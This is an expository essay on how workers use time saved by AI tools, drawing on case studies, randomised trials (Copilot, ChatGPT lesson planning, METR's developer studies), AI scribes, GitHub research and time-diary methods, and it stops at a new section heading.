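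The banks put the rest of the saving into new branches. Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, an opinion column, cites Bessen's figures that the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to about 13, while the number of urban branches grew by 43%. A branch that needs fewer staff is cheaper to run, so banks could open branches in places where doing so had not been worthwhile before.

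These figures imply a slight fall in teller jobs. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 people, while 143 branches with 13 each employ about 1,860. New urban branches replaced only most of the lost jobs, so any growth in the total needs another explanation, such as branches outside the cities. American lawmakers were also relaxing limits on where banks could open branches, which would have encouraged expansion even without the machines.

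A longer series overstates how much teller jobs grew while ATMs spread. Teller jobs grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*. But if the number rose only slightly as ATMs spread, much of that growth must have happened before they were common.

Teller employment has since fallen a long way, which people who still tell this story as a success usually leave out. The likely cause is online and mobile banking. Cash machines took over one of the teller's tasks, but customers still had reasons to come inside, where a teller could sell them something. With a banking app, many customers have no reason to visit the branch, so tellers lose not only cash handling but also the conversations with customers that had filled their freed time for decades.

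### AI at a 200-person technology company

The bank's managers decided what would happen to the time that imaging saved, whereas workers at the technology company studied in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026) mostly filled their saved time themselves. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, from the business school at the University of California, Berkeley, published these early findings in Harvard Business Review.

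The company had about 200 employees. It did not require anyone to use AI but offered subscriptions to all staff, according to ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it*. The study lasted eight months, from April to December 2025 according to a blog post by Willison (2026). Ye was regularly on site, sitting in on meetings and watching how people moved between tasks. She also interviewed more than 40 people from different parts of the company, asking them to describe their work and what had changed. She told Laura Counts of the business school that the researchers had begun without a hypothesis about whether AI would reduce or increase work.

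They found that people worked faster, on a wider range of tasks and for more hours of the day, "often without being asked to do so". Ye described three ways this happened.

People took on work that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They also worked during what used to be breaks, because typing a request to an AI takes little effort. Someone might send one over lunch, just before a meeting, or in the evening when an idea came up. They also did several things at once, such as leaving an AI to run in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

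Counts describes the finding as AI not freeing up time, but in the sense used here it did, assuming the tools made people faster. The workers worked through all of the saved hours and some of their breaks and evenings, so on-the-job leisure seems to have shrunk.

The two-task example makes this less surprising, even if one thinks of AI as a way to finish early. The tool in that example raised the value of every hour the worker had, and when an hour of work produces more, there is more reason to work another one. The model could not show workers adding hours because it fixed the week at 40 hours.

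It is harder to say whether the workers wanted this. Ye was struck that they talked of momentum and of being able to do more while they were using the tools, yet some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off when they looked back over their work more broadly. She also warns that voluntary extra effort can become the expected standard, so that people feel pressure to do even more. If that happened at the company, the extra work would have been the workers' own choice in the first few months but less so later.

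The evidence for longer hours comes from observation and from what people said, without measured working hours or a similar company without AI for comparison. Studies that use time diaries and software logs can better measure how much longer people work. However, eight months on site provides good evidence of how the hours grew longer. A survey that asked only about hours saved would probably have missed the requests sent over lunch, since few people would think to count them as work.

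### Anthropic's study of its own engineers

Software engineers at Anthropic use Claude, the AI model their employer makes and sells, for much of their work. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and 200,000 session logs from the company's coding tool, Claude Code. The company has an obvious interest in the results. It conducted the survey and interviews in August 2025, and its models have improved a great deal since then.

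On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done because of it. For most kinds of task, they reported spending a little less time and producing a lot more. This pattern looks like the "more of the same" row in the office worker's table, as the models would predict for software.

Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. They mentioned dashboards, documentation, tests, experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand, and small fixes that people had put off. The logs offer some support, because 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were small fixes of this sort, but they cannot show whether someone would eventually have made those fixes anyway.

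The 27% is a rough number. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* prints the questionnaire, in which respondents estimated what share of the work "wouldn't have happened otherwise" by choosing one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of these bands, an engineer who did nothing new counted as 10%. Respondents also had to imagine what they and all their colleagues would have done in a world without the tool.

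Even if the number is right, it is a share of the work done with Claude, not of the time saved. An AI that builds a dashboard in the background takes very little of the engineer's time. Anthropic acknowledges that its data do not show where the saved time went, and lists more engineering, other tasks, checking Claude's output and life outside work as possibilities.

The new work is, by definition, work that was not worth doing before, but it can become higher-value work when AI reduces the time it takes. Suppose a dashboard would save a team two hours but take eight hours to build, so it isn't worth building. If an engineer can build it with Claude in half an hour, the two hours she saves the team may be a better return on her time than she gets from the rest of her day. A task from the bottom of her list can thus become one of the most valuable per hour simply because it now takes less time.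 People usually seem to mean something quite different when they hope that AI will free them for more important things.

Some engineers did describe such a move, keeping high-level design for themselves and handing over tasks that were dull or easy to check. But reading code made up much of the work that replaced writing it. One person estimated that reviewing and revising had become at least 70% of their job. More than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. Some spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did.

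The engineers disagreed about whether the new mix was better. One had expected to feel scared or bored by now but was excited, and had realised that they enjoyed the result rather than writing the code. Another said that "spending your day prompting Claude is not very fun or fulfilling". Claude also saved time that nobody had asked to save. Junior staff took their questions to it, so senior engineers spent less time answering them. One senior engineer was sad about this because answering questions had been a good part of the job, though a productivity measure would count those hours as a gain.

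Respondents were not anonymous and were describing their own employer's product. About half answered a general post on the company's internal channels, which probably attracted people with strong views about Claude. These problems could easily inflate the productivity figures. They cast less doubt on the complaints, since employees have little reason to invent drawbacks in their employer's product.

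### The disavowed study of materials scientists

For about six months, the best-known evidence on time freed by AI was *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It described an experiment in which a large company gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool that proposed new materials. According to the paper, the tool took over most of the work of coming up with ideas, and the scientists shifted to judging its suggestions. Those with good judgement found far more materials, while others wasted time testing bad candidates. The company then supposedly changed its hiring and firing to favour good judgement.

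It was an almost perfect example of automation moving skilled people to work that needed their skill. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, The Economist and The Wall Street Journal covered it, and two leading MIT economists praised it. The US Congressional Research Service cited it in March 2025 in a report on case studies of generative AI at work, and the European Central Bank cited it in April.

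By then MIT had already begun a confidential review. Its outcome remains confidential, but in May MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) said the university wanted the paper withdrawn and had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers thanks in a footnote, had brought their concerns to the university, and they asked people not to rely on the paper's findings. Toner-Rodgers is no longer at MIT.

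The Wall Street Journal later reported that the MIT student appeared to have invented the whole study, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *How An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*. Corning and 3M, two large materials companies, told the newspaper that they had not run the experiment or shared data with him. He told other students that the data were real, but that he had faked the agreement to use them after the company wanted to withdraw.

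On either account, the paper is no evidence about what scientists do with freed time. They may well move from proposing materials to judging them when they get such a tool, but the paper neither supports nor refutes this. Other work still repeats the claim that AI shifts scientists towards judgement, so anyone who reads it, especially in something written between late 2024 and mid-2025, should check whether it comes from this paper.

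### From one workplace to the next

Watching a workplace over time can reveal causes that a before-and-after comparison would hide. The number of exceptions clerks at Cabot fell by 28% between 1994 and 1996, but Autor and colleagues knew the order of events and could see that most of the fall came before the images were introduced. Someone who had only counted the clerks in those two years would probably have credited the new technology with the whole fall. Autor and colleagues also knew that an equipment vendor's template had shaped the jobs downstairs, while the clerks' complaints had shaped those upstairs.

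One good case is also enough to disprove a claim that something always happens. The Cabot case disproves both the claim that cheque imaging by itself makes jobs narrower and the claim that it makes them broader.

A single case cannot show how common an outcome is. A manager remarked that some banks kept their exceptions clerks specialised after imaging, but we cannot tell from this whether it was three banks or most of them. The two recent cases are not a cross-section of workplaces either, since both are technology companies, one of which makes the tool, and both were willing to have someone examine how their staff used AI. Staff at a hospital or an insurance office might use the same saved hour very differently.

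Events at a single workplace can also add to its staff's work. If the company that Ye observed had been preparing a big product launch in the autumn of 2025, its staff would have worked through lunch with or without AI. Interviews might have revealed the launch, but they could not have shown how much of the extra work it caused.

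## Randomised trials of AI tools at work

If the company had given AI to a random half of its staff, both halves would have worked on the same product launch, and any difference between their hours would have come from the AI or from chance.

Random access also prevents bias from differences between people who take up a new tool and people who don't. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied office workers who could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Those who had spent more time in meetings before they got Copilot used it more often, and those who had read more emails used it less. Simply comparing users with non-users would therefore show that users read less email, even if Copilot had no effect. In the trial, licences were assigned at random, so the two groups started out alike, with one spending 11.6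 hours a week on email and the other 11.7.

Some people who get a licence never use it. Leaving them out would bring the old problem back, because the people who ignore a tool are not a random group. Researchers therefore compare everyone they offered the tool with everyone they didn't, whether or not anybody used it. They call the difference the intent-to-treat effect:

intent-to-treat effect = average outcome of everyone offered the tool − average outcome of everyone else

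This is the number an employer needs when deciding whether to buy licences for a department. A worker who plans to use the tool will care more about the effect on users, which researchers estimate with a second step:

effect on users = intent-to-treat effect / (share of users among those offered it − share of users among everyone else)

If offering workers an AI tool saves them an average of one hour a week, and half of them use it while nobody without the offer does, dividing one hour by one half gives an average saving of two hours per user. This calculation is correct only if the offer had no effect on workers who didn't use the tool.

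### Two fewer hours of email

The Copilot trial ran at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms chose 7,137 staff to take part, and about half of them got Copilot for six months, though they did not have to use it. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft. Dillon and colleagues say the company reviewed the paper for privacy but had no say in the results.

In the latest version of the paper, workers who used Copilot spent about two fewer hours a week on email (17% less) and about 22 fewer minutes working outside their regular hours. Dillon and colleagues detected no change in the quantity or mix of tasks. About 80% of the workers with a licence counted as users. Collab365 Spaces, a training firm, gives the average saving for everyone with a licence as 1.4 hours a week, or 12%, in its summary, *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*.

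Earlier versions gave users a larger saving, and people still quote those figures.

| Version | Firms | Workers | Who counts as a user | Email hours saved per user | Email hours saved per person offered Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 56 | Over 6,000 | Used it in at least 42% of weeks | Nearly 3 | 1.4 |
| May 2025 | 66 | 7,137 | Used it in at least half of the weeks | 3.6 | 1.3 |
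| Latest | 66 | 7,137 | The 80% who used it, in the second half of the trial | About 2 | 1.4 |

The intent-to-treat figure barely changed between versions, while the figure for users rose and then fell by almost half, probably mostly because the definition of a user changed. In the May version, a licence raised the share of frequent users by about 36 percentage points, so the figure for users was roughly 1.3 hours divided by 0.36. A worker who used Copilot one week in three was counted as a non-user, and any time she saved, perhaps half an hour a week, was attributed to the frequent users. Counting her as a user lowers the average saving per user.

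### What Microsoft's logs recorded

The two hours are time in email sessions, which can include time spent on other work. Microsoft's software logged when each worker opened an email, and Dillon and colleagues treated a run of emails with gaps of less than 15 minutes as one session. If the office worker spends an hour writing a report and glances at her inbox every ten minutes, the logs show an hour of email, although she read for only a few minutes. If Copilot's summaries let her look once an hour instead, she saves a few minutes and is interrupted far less often, but her logged email time falls by nearly an hour.

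*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the same experiment, counts only the time people spent reading emails. It puts the saving at 12 minutes a week for everyone with access and half an hour for regular users. Faster replies may account for some of the gap between 12 minutes and 1.4 hours, and the rest may come from people checking their inboxes less often. Checking less often is useful because it means fewer interruptions, but it doesn't free up that time for other work.

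Workers with Copilot replied to about as many email conversations as before, around 14 a week, and replied no more slowly. Email is therefore much like a task with a quota, in that people who can answer messages faster have no reason to answer more of them.

The logs give much less information about where the time went. In the May version, frequent users gained about four hours a week of "concentration time", which the paper defines as any stretch of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email. The measure therefore includes long lunches as well as careful analysis.

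The fall in work outside regular hours is more informative. It suggests that about a fifth of the two hours came from evenings and early mornings, a small move towards a shorter day. Each person's regular hours were the eight in which they had been most active before the trial. But the May version measured only email outside those hours, so a worker who replaced evening email with evening spreadsheets would also have seemed to stop work earlier.

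### Does "no detected shift" rule out a moderate one?

The May version gives enough detail to check its estimates. A standard error measures how far chance could have moved an estimate, and the true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. The table applies this range to the estimates for everyone offered Copilot, whether or not they used it. The rows for Microsoft Word cover only people who already used Word regularly.

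| Weekly outcome | Average before the trial | Estimated change | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email sessions | 11.7 hours | 77 minutes less | 55 to 100 minutes less |
| Video meetings | 5.2 hours | 5 minutes more | No change to 10 minutes more |
| Time in Word | 1.6 hours | 7 minutes more | 5 minutes less to 18 minutes more |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | 4% more | 2% fewer to 10% more |

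The trial rules out all but a small change in meetings, but it can't rule out a larger change in documents. A worker could have put 18 of her 77 saved minutes into Word, or completed 10% more documents, without the trial detecting it. There was one faint sign of extra output, a small rise in finished documents that several people had worked on.

Meetings and Word would account for only 28 of the 77 minutes, even at the top of both ranges. The other 49 went to activities that these measures don't cover. Email, video meetings and Word together took up about 18.5 hours a week, less than half of a 40-hour job. The table doesn't record time spent on the rest, which includes spreadsheets, phone calls, conversations, coffee breaks and visits to clients.

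The logs also record which programs workers use, not what they use them for. A worker who switches from writing minutes to writing a strategy paper still spends the same time in Word. Dillon and colleagues could not read anything people wrote, so they would have missed this kind of change however many workers they had studied. Their result is good evidence against a large move into meetings or document writing during the first six months, but weak evidence against a move to higher-value work.

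### Why meetings stayed the same

People with Copilot used it most often in Teams, Microsoft's video meeting program, where it could summarise a discussion or list agreed tasks. But they did not spend less time in meetings.

Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that teams move more work into meetings when Copilot makes meetings better. If Copilot takes the notes, a team may decide to brainstorm in a meeting instead of by email, which could cancel out the time saved by shortening other meetings. The same thing happens in the two-task example at σ = 1, where all the time saved on a task stays on that task.

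The second explanation is that workers can't shorten meetings on their own. An office worker can change how she handles her inbox without asking anyone, but the whole team has to agree to cut a weekly project meeting from an hour to 45 minutes. Few teams had a reason to reconsider their meetings, because Microsoft sold each firm at most 300 licences and the typical worker in the trial had only one close colleague with Copilot.

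The details favour the second explanation. If meetings had been taking on new work while losing old work, the kinds of meeting people attended should have changed, but they hardly did. There was a very slight change in how often people joined late or left early, which individuals could decide for themselves.

Workers whose close colleagues were more likely to have Copilot changed their meetings no more than other workers did. But even in that group, only 37% of close colleagues had it on average, so the comparison shows little about teams in which everybody has the tool. Firms have had two more years to reorganise since the trial, and meetings might well be shorter in a new trial of whole teams.

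### Teachers who planned lessons with ChatGPT

A teacher who finishes planning a lesson early has another lesson to plan and probably some marking to do. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds research in schools, paid for a trial with 259 teachers in 68 secondary schools. Researchers randomly assigned 129 of them, in 34 schools, to use ChatGPT with a written guide when they prepared science lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13. The rest agreed to prepare theirs without generative AI.

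The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), which evaluated the trial, found that the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week on this preparation, while the other teachers spent 81.5, a saving of about 25 minutes, or 31%. The teachers used ChatGPT 3.5, the free model of summer 2024, so the size of the saving is now mostly of historical interest. They used it for only one or two parts of a lesson, usually to write quiz questions or find ideas for activities.

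NFER's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* reports that teachers typically said they used the saved time for other planning or teaching tasks, or to reduce their overall workload. The trial did not measure differences between the two groups in these uses of time, so the teachers' answers don't show how many of the 25 minutes went to marking and how many to getting home sooner.

The trial's organisers also asked teachers not to do more preparation than usual, which stopped them from using ChatGPT to make the lessons in the trial more elaborate. This kept the amount of preparation roughly fixed, so the 25 minutes is a clean measure of freed time. But it also ruled out one of the five destinations in advance. Without the instruction, a teacher might have spent all the saved time on better worksheets for the same class.

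It would be harder today to get the comparison group to promise not to use AI. Poet and Aston note in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that by August 2024, 57% of teachers said they used at least one AI tool for school work.

### Doctors with AI note-takers

Doctors often have to choose between seeing the next patient and finishing the notes on the last one. An AI scribe listens to the consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor then corrects. Several large non-randomised studies have measured the time this saves, and they show how much researchers can learn from such studies and what the limits are.

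The broadest of them, by Rotenstein and colleagues, followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health centres and compared changes in time use between the 1,809 who adopted a scribe and those who did not. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the study, gives the difference for adopters as 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the records system as a whole for every eight scheduled hours.

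If adopters saved 16 minutes on notes but spent only 13 fewer minutes in the records system overall, they may have spent about three minutes on something else in it, such as test results or messages from patients. The margins of error overlap, so the three-minute difference could also be noise. Time in the records system doesn't show whether the other 13 minutes went to patients, breaks, colleagues or home.

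*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* covers 10,344 emergency department visits, in which doctors chose patient by patient whether to use the scribe. They used it in 18% of visits, and notes took about 73 seconds less with it, a fall of 28%. Doctors may have used the scribe for straightforward patients, whose notes would have been short anyway. This explanation is less likely because adjusting for how ill and how complicated the patients were hardly changed the saving, which was 65 seconds in the raw data. Doctors may still have had unrecorded reasons for using the scribe, a doubt that randomising its use by visit would have removed.

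At 73 seconds a patient, a doctor who used the scribe for 20 patients in a shift would save about 24 minutes. It isn't clear that the emergency doctors went home sooner. Studies of other specialties found less after-hours paperwork, including a 30% fall in primary care, but there was no such fall among the emergency doctors. A plausible explanation is that they used the time to see more patients, since they probably had someone waiting, whereas family doctors could finish notes they would otherwise have taken home. Only a count of patients seen per shift could confirm this.

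There is little evidence on whether clinicians spend the time they save on patients. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* compared 263 clinicians before and after 30 days with a scribe. Urgent access to care, after-hours documentation and the attention clinicians gave to patients all improved, and the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The improvement in urgent access would fit with doctors seeing extra patients. But attributing these changes to the scribe requires assuming that nothing else changed in those 30 days, and enthusiasm for a new tool can easily last a month. Another pilot, at a single medical group, found no significant change in burnout.

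That pilot, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, also compared clinicians' reports with the records system's logs. The logs showed clinicians spending 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour less in a five-day week. Most of the clinicians, however, reported saving hours a week just on records work done outside clinic time. The logged figure covers only the heaviest users of the scribe, who should have saved the most, so comparing the same group on both measures might show an even larger gap.

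The clinicians could be partly right. A doctor who now finishes her notes between patients instead of at home may gain several evening hours a week, even if the notes take only an hour less in total, because the rest of the work has moved into her afternoons. But it is at least as likely that the clinicians overestimated the time they saved, and a trial with software developers found a much clearer case of overestimation.

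### METR's trial with software developers

Between February and June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, paid 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they knew well. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most small enough to finish in an hour or two. For each task, the developer first estimated how long it would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Because METR randomised tasks rather than people, every developer worked both with and without access to AI, so neither condition could look better just because it had faster developers.

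The developers expected AI to cut their task times by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from 2% to 39%. It is much more certain that the belief in a 20% saving was wrong, because a saving of that size is far outside this range.

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant gives reasons for caution in interpreting the slowdown. They submitted neat, well-defined tasks and held back important or daunting ones, because they did not want to risk having to do those without AI. They also left out large, open-ended work, although AI might have helped more with it. They thought models released around the end of the trial needed far less guidance.

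These are good reasons to doubt that AI slowed down these developers' work as a whole. But they don't explain why the developers' forecasts differed from METR's measurements, since both covered the same tasks.

### How the choice of tasks spoiled the follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers, with a range from 38% less to 9% more, and 4% less time for the new developers, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) calls these results an unreliable signal and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

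The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, especially as METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on six of them and by 60% on the other four, so the average saving is 30%. If she submits only the first six to the experiment, the measured saving will be 10% even if the randomisation works perfectly, because it ensures a fair comparison only among the tasks she submits.

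After tasks were randomly assigned, some developers were also less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, the finished tasks made work without AI look faster than it was.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, estimates how large the true effect could be. It fills in the missing tasks and developers with assumptions that deliberately favour AI and arrives at a speed-up of about 20%, which the analyst does not offer as a best guess. This estimate suggests that accounting for missing tasks alone would not raise METR's result to the doubling or tripling of speed that some developers report, at least for the tools of late 2025. Neither experiment tested the agents of late 2026, which are far more capable.

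A measurement problem in the follow-up also gives some indication of where freed time goes. Some developers started an AI agent on one task and worked on an unrelated one while they waited. If the agent runs for 40 minutes and the developer spends 30 of them fixing another bug, it's unclear whether the first task took her 40 minutes or 10. Others said they now took on different kinds of task that suited AI. Timing the same task with and without AI misses both changes, which may matter more than the speed-up for understanding how people use saved time.

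METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, fixed tasks that every participant must do, and randomly assigning developers instead of tasks. Randomly assigning developers would prevent them from withholding selected tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts may agree to spend weeks without AI. The Copilot trial mostly avoided this problem because the tool was new and scarce, so workers without a licence were not giving up something they relied on.

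### What this means for self-reported savings

The developers in METR's trial were better placed than most people to compare work with and without AI, because they knew the work, had estimated each task in advance and were keeping track of their time. They still misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Respondents to the St. Louis Fed survey had to imagine a whole week without AI, so their answers show how much time they feel they save rather than measured hours.

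No simple correction will fix workers' estimates of the time AI saves them. The developers' estimates were off by about 40 percentage points, but that figure comes from 16 people using the tools of early 2025, and there is no reason to expect the same error from a teacher or from someone who runs five agents at once. Some users could even underestimate the time saved, if an agent does a job they don't think to count.

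We also don't know why the developers were wrong. They may have judged effort instead of time. One developer in the second experiment compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, a comparison that is as much about effort as about time. If so, their reports about time contain real information about how much easier the work felt.

METR (2026) has since run a survey that asks people separately how much faster they work with AI and how much more value they produce, but it warns that respondents struggle with complicated questions about quantities. People should answer simpler questions more reliably. A teacher can probably remember that she left at four on Thursday, but to say that she did so because of ChatGPT, she has to imagine when she would have left without it.

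A trial can show where saved time goes without asking any teacher what AI did for her. The ChatGPT group spent 25 minutes less on lesson planning than the other group. If both groups of teachers had kept a diary of their whole week, comparing the diaries would have shown where that time went, such as extra marking, longer breaks or an earlier trip home.

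## Work records and time diaries

Diaries and software logs also exist for many people who never took part in a trial. Nobody assigned AI to these people at random, so researchers need another reason to think that those with AI would otherwise have behaved like those without it. That reason is quite good when a study compares software developers who ranked just above and just below a cut-off, but there is almost none when a company that sells monitoring software compares people who use AI with people who don't.

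### A cut-off for free GitHub Copilot

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, sells GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a person types. It is a different product from the Copilot for email and meetings. When GitHub Copilot went on general sale in June 2022, GitHub gave it free to leading "maintainers" of open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. Maintainers write code and also look after the project, for instance by deciding which changes from other people to accept.

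GitHub used an internal ranking with a threshold to decide which developers got free access to Copilot. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) compares developers close to that threshold, using weekly records from a panel of 187,489 developers. The researchers explain in GitHub's *Inside the research* that developers just above and just below the threshold are roughly identical, so which of them got free access is close to chance. Developers who missed out could still pay for Copilot, but free access raised use. The comparison would fail if something else, such as another perk, changed at the same rank, or if people could push themselves over the threshold, which is hard to do when the ranking is internal. Two of the five researchers worked for GitHub or Microsoft, and GitHub helped fund the study.

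Maintainers with free access to Copilot did relatively more coding and less project management, which includes helping other developers with problems, proposing ideas and discussing long-term aims. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025), the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's summary of the research, reports that coding rose by 5.4% as a share of all activity and project management fell by 10%. The maintainers also worked more on their own and less with others, perhaps because they could ask Copilot instead of a colleague. On average, they joined 15 more new projects than peers without free access.

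These figures are shares of logged activities, which a tool can change even if workers spend the same hours on each task. In the two-task example at σ = 1, doubling the worker's speed on task 1 leaves her hours unchanged but raises task 1 from half of her output to two-thirds. Hoffmann and colleagues use a model of the same form, in which faster coding reduces time spent on project management only if σ is above one. Because project management's share of logged activities can fall even at σ = 1, a smaller share is weaker evidence of a reduction in hours than it appears.

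The summary is also unclear about whether 5.4 and 10 are percentages or percentage points. If they are percentage points, faster coding alone can't explain the changes, because project management fell by more than coding rose. Faster coding could explain them if they are percentages, provided coding already made up about two-thirds of what the maintainers did.

### Is more coding higher-value work?

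The maintainers would probably see a shift to coding as a move to higher-value work, judging by how fulfilling they find it. In earlier surveys they complained of too little time for coding and too much management. Hoffmann and colleagues describe how this happens when someone who writes good code attracts users, who then make requests.

The value to the project is harder to judge. A maintainer who answers a newcomer's question may gain the project another contributor, and an hour spent discussing the project's direction may save months of work on the wrong feature, though neither activity adds code. But newcomers may now be asking an AI some of those questions, in which case the project loses little when the maintainer spends less time on them. Counts of activities can't show which of these is happening.

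Pay is only an indirect measure because many maintainers are volunteers. Developers with free access encountered almost 22% more new programming languages, and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports an estimate that a new language adds $1,683 a year to a developer's earning potential. The researchers call their calculation from this figure back-of-the-envelope, and developers who encounter a language do not necessarily know it well enough to earn money from it.

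Copilot mainly sped up coding, the part of the job that maintainers already liked, and they did more of it. This differs from the usual story, in which AI takes over the chores and people return to the work they care about. The study supports the idea that people put saved time back into the faster task when they want more of its output. It did not test what maintainers would do if a tool answered their users' requests for them.

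### When saved time becomes someone else's task

Most changes to an open-source project arrive as pull requests, which are proposed edits. AI lets contributors write these faster, but a maintainer still has to review each one before the project accepts it.

In June 2021, GitHub released an early preview of Copilot that supported only some programming languages. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compares projects in those languages with projects in others after the release. Projects in the supported languages received more code and more pull requests, and the pull requests went through 2.4% more revisions. Experienced developers reviewed more code and wrote less of their own.

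This comparison is weaker than the one at the cut-off because GitHub may have supported the languages that were already attracting newcomers, whose code needs more correction with or without AI.

A second study, *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024), uses GitHub's own data on who used Copilot. After projects adopted Copilot, code contributions rose by 5.9% and coordination time by 8%, according to *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review. Core developers, who know a project well, benefited more than occasional contributors, whose work also caused more of the extra coordination.

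Suppose a contributor saves an hour by writing a change with AI, and the maintainer then spends 20 more minutes than usual checking it and sending it back. The contributor could truthfully report in a survey that AI saved her an hour, but together they saved only 40 minutes. Few others can do the maintainer's work, so the project might even be worse off if 20 minutes of the maintainer's time is worth more than an hour of the contributor's.

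Maintainers wrote less code in one study and relatively more in another. Both findings can be true, because maintainers on either side of GitHub's cut-off received pull requests from people who used AI. The extra reviewing fell on both groups, so it drops out of the comparison between them. The table shows how this could work, with invented numbers.

| A maintainer's week | Coding (hours) | Reviewing and managing (hours) |
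|---|---|---|
| Before anyone had Copilot | 20 | 20 |
| Others have Copilot, she does not | 15 | 25 |
| Others have Copilot, and so does she | 17 | 23 |

A comparison at the cut-off shows that Copilot adds two hours of coding, the difference between the last two rows. But she has lost three hours of coding over time, from the first row to the last. An employer who plans to give AI to a whole department needs to know this change over time, which a comparison at the cut-off can't measure.

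All three studies cover tools from 2021 to 2024, which mostly completed code that a person had started. Agents now write entire pull requests, and other agents can review them, so the burden on maintainers could have increased or decreased since then.

### Customer-support agents and the queue

A maintainer can at least leave a pull request until tomorrow, but a customer-support agent has to take the next person in the queue.

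In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 support agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. They compared agents who already had it with those still waiting, and estimated that it raised the problems an agent resolved per hour by 14%, with the largest gains among new and less skilled agents. The estimate would be too high if the company had given the tool first to people who were about to improve anyway.

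At two problems an hour, an agent used to resolve 80 in a 40-hour week. At the new speed, those 80 take her about 35 hours. As long as customers are waiting, she will spend the other five hours resolving 11 more. That is "more of the same task", but nobody weighed it against other uses of the time. If the queue runs out, she gets a few idle minutes between chats until a manager notices and schedules fewer agents.

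The agents may also have benefited in ways that a count of resolved problems can't measure. Customers wrote more politely, fewer of them asked for a manager, and fewer agents quit, so an hour of work with the assistant may have been easier as well as more productive.

### Diaries and remembered hours

To find out whether people work longer or shorter days, researchers usually ask them how many hours they work in a normal week. People then have to average their busy and slow weeks and decide whether lunch and evening emails count. In the American Time Use Survey, run by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, an interviewer instead asks them to go through the previous day, which is recorded in 15-minute intervals. Remembering what you did at three o'clock yesterday is easier than calculating an average. The day also has to add up to 24 hours, so people who overstate their work must understate the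 time they spent on something else.

People tend to round their hours when they report them from memory. *AI and the Extended Workday* reports that 37.5% of respondents in this survey put their usual week at exactly 40 hours. Many of them have 40-hour contracts, but few people work exactly 40 hours every week. If AI cut the office worker's week from 40 hours to 38, she might still answer 40, and none of the saving would appear in the data.

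People also tend to overestimate how many hours they work. In *The Overestimated Workweek Revisited*, Robinson and colleagues (2011) compared Americans' estimates with their time diaries and found that the estimates were roughly 5 to 10% higher, with a bigger gap for people who reported very long weeks. Part of that bigger gap is a statistical effect, because greatly overestimating your hours makes you more likely to be counted in the long-hours group. But if busy people do overestimate more, and also use more AI, a survey of remembered hours will make AI users' weeks look longer than they are.

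Diaries probably miss most of the requests that Ranganathan and Ye saw people send to an AI over lunch. The American survey also covers only one day per person, which researchers multiply by seven to get a week. A nine-hour Tuesday becomes a 63-hour week, and a free Sunday becomes a week without work. Averages over thousands of people can still be accurate, but researchers can't use these diaries to follow one worker before and after she gets a new tool. The diaries also record that she was working, but not whether she was writing reports or chasing invoices. Of the five destinations for freed time, they are therefore useful mainly for leisure and shorter hours.

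### AI exposure and the length of the working day

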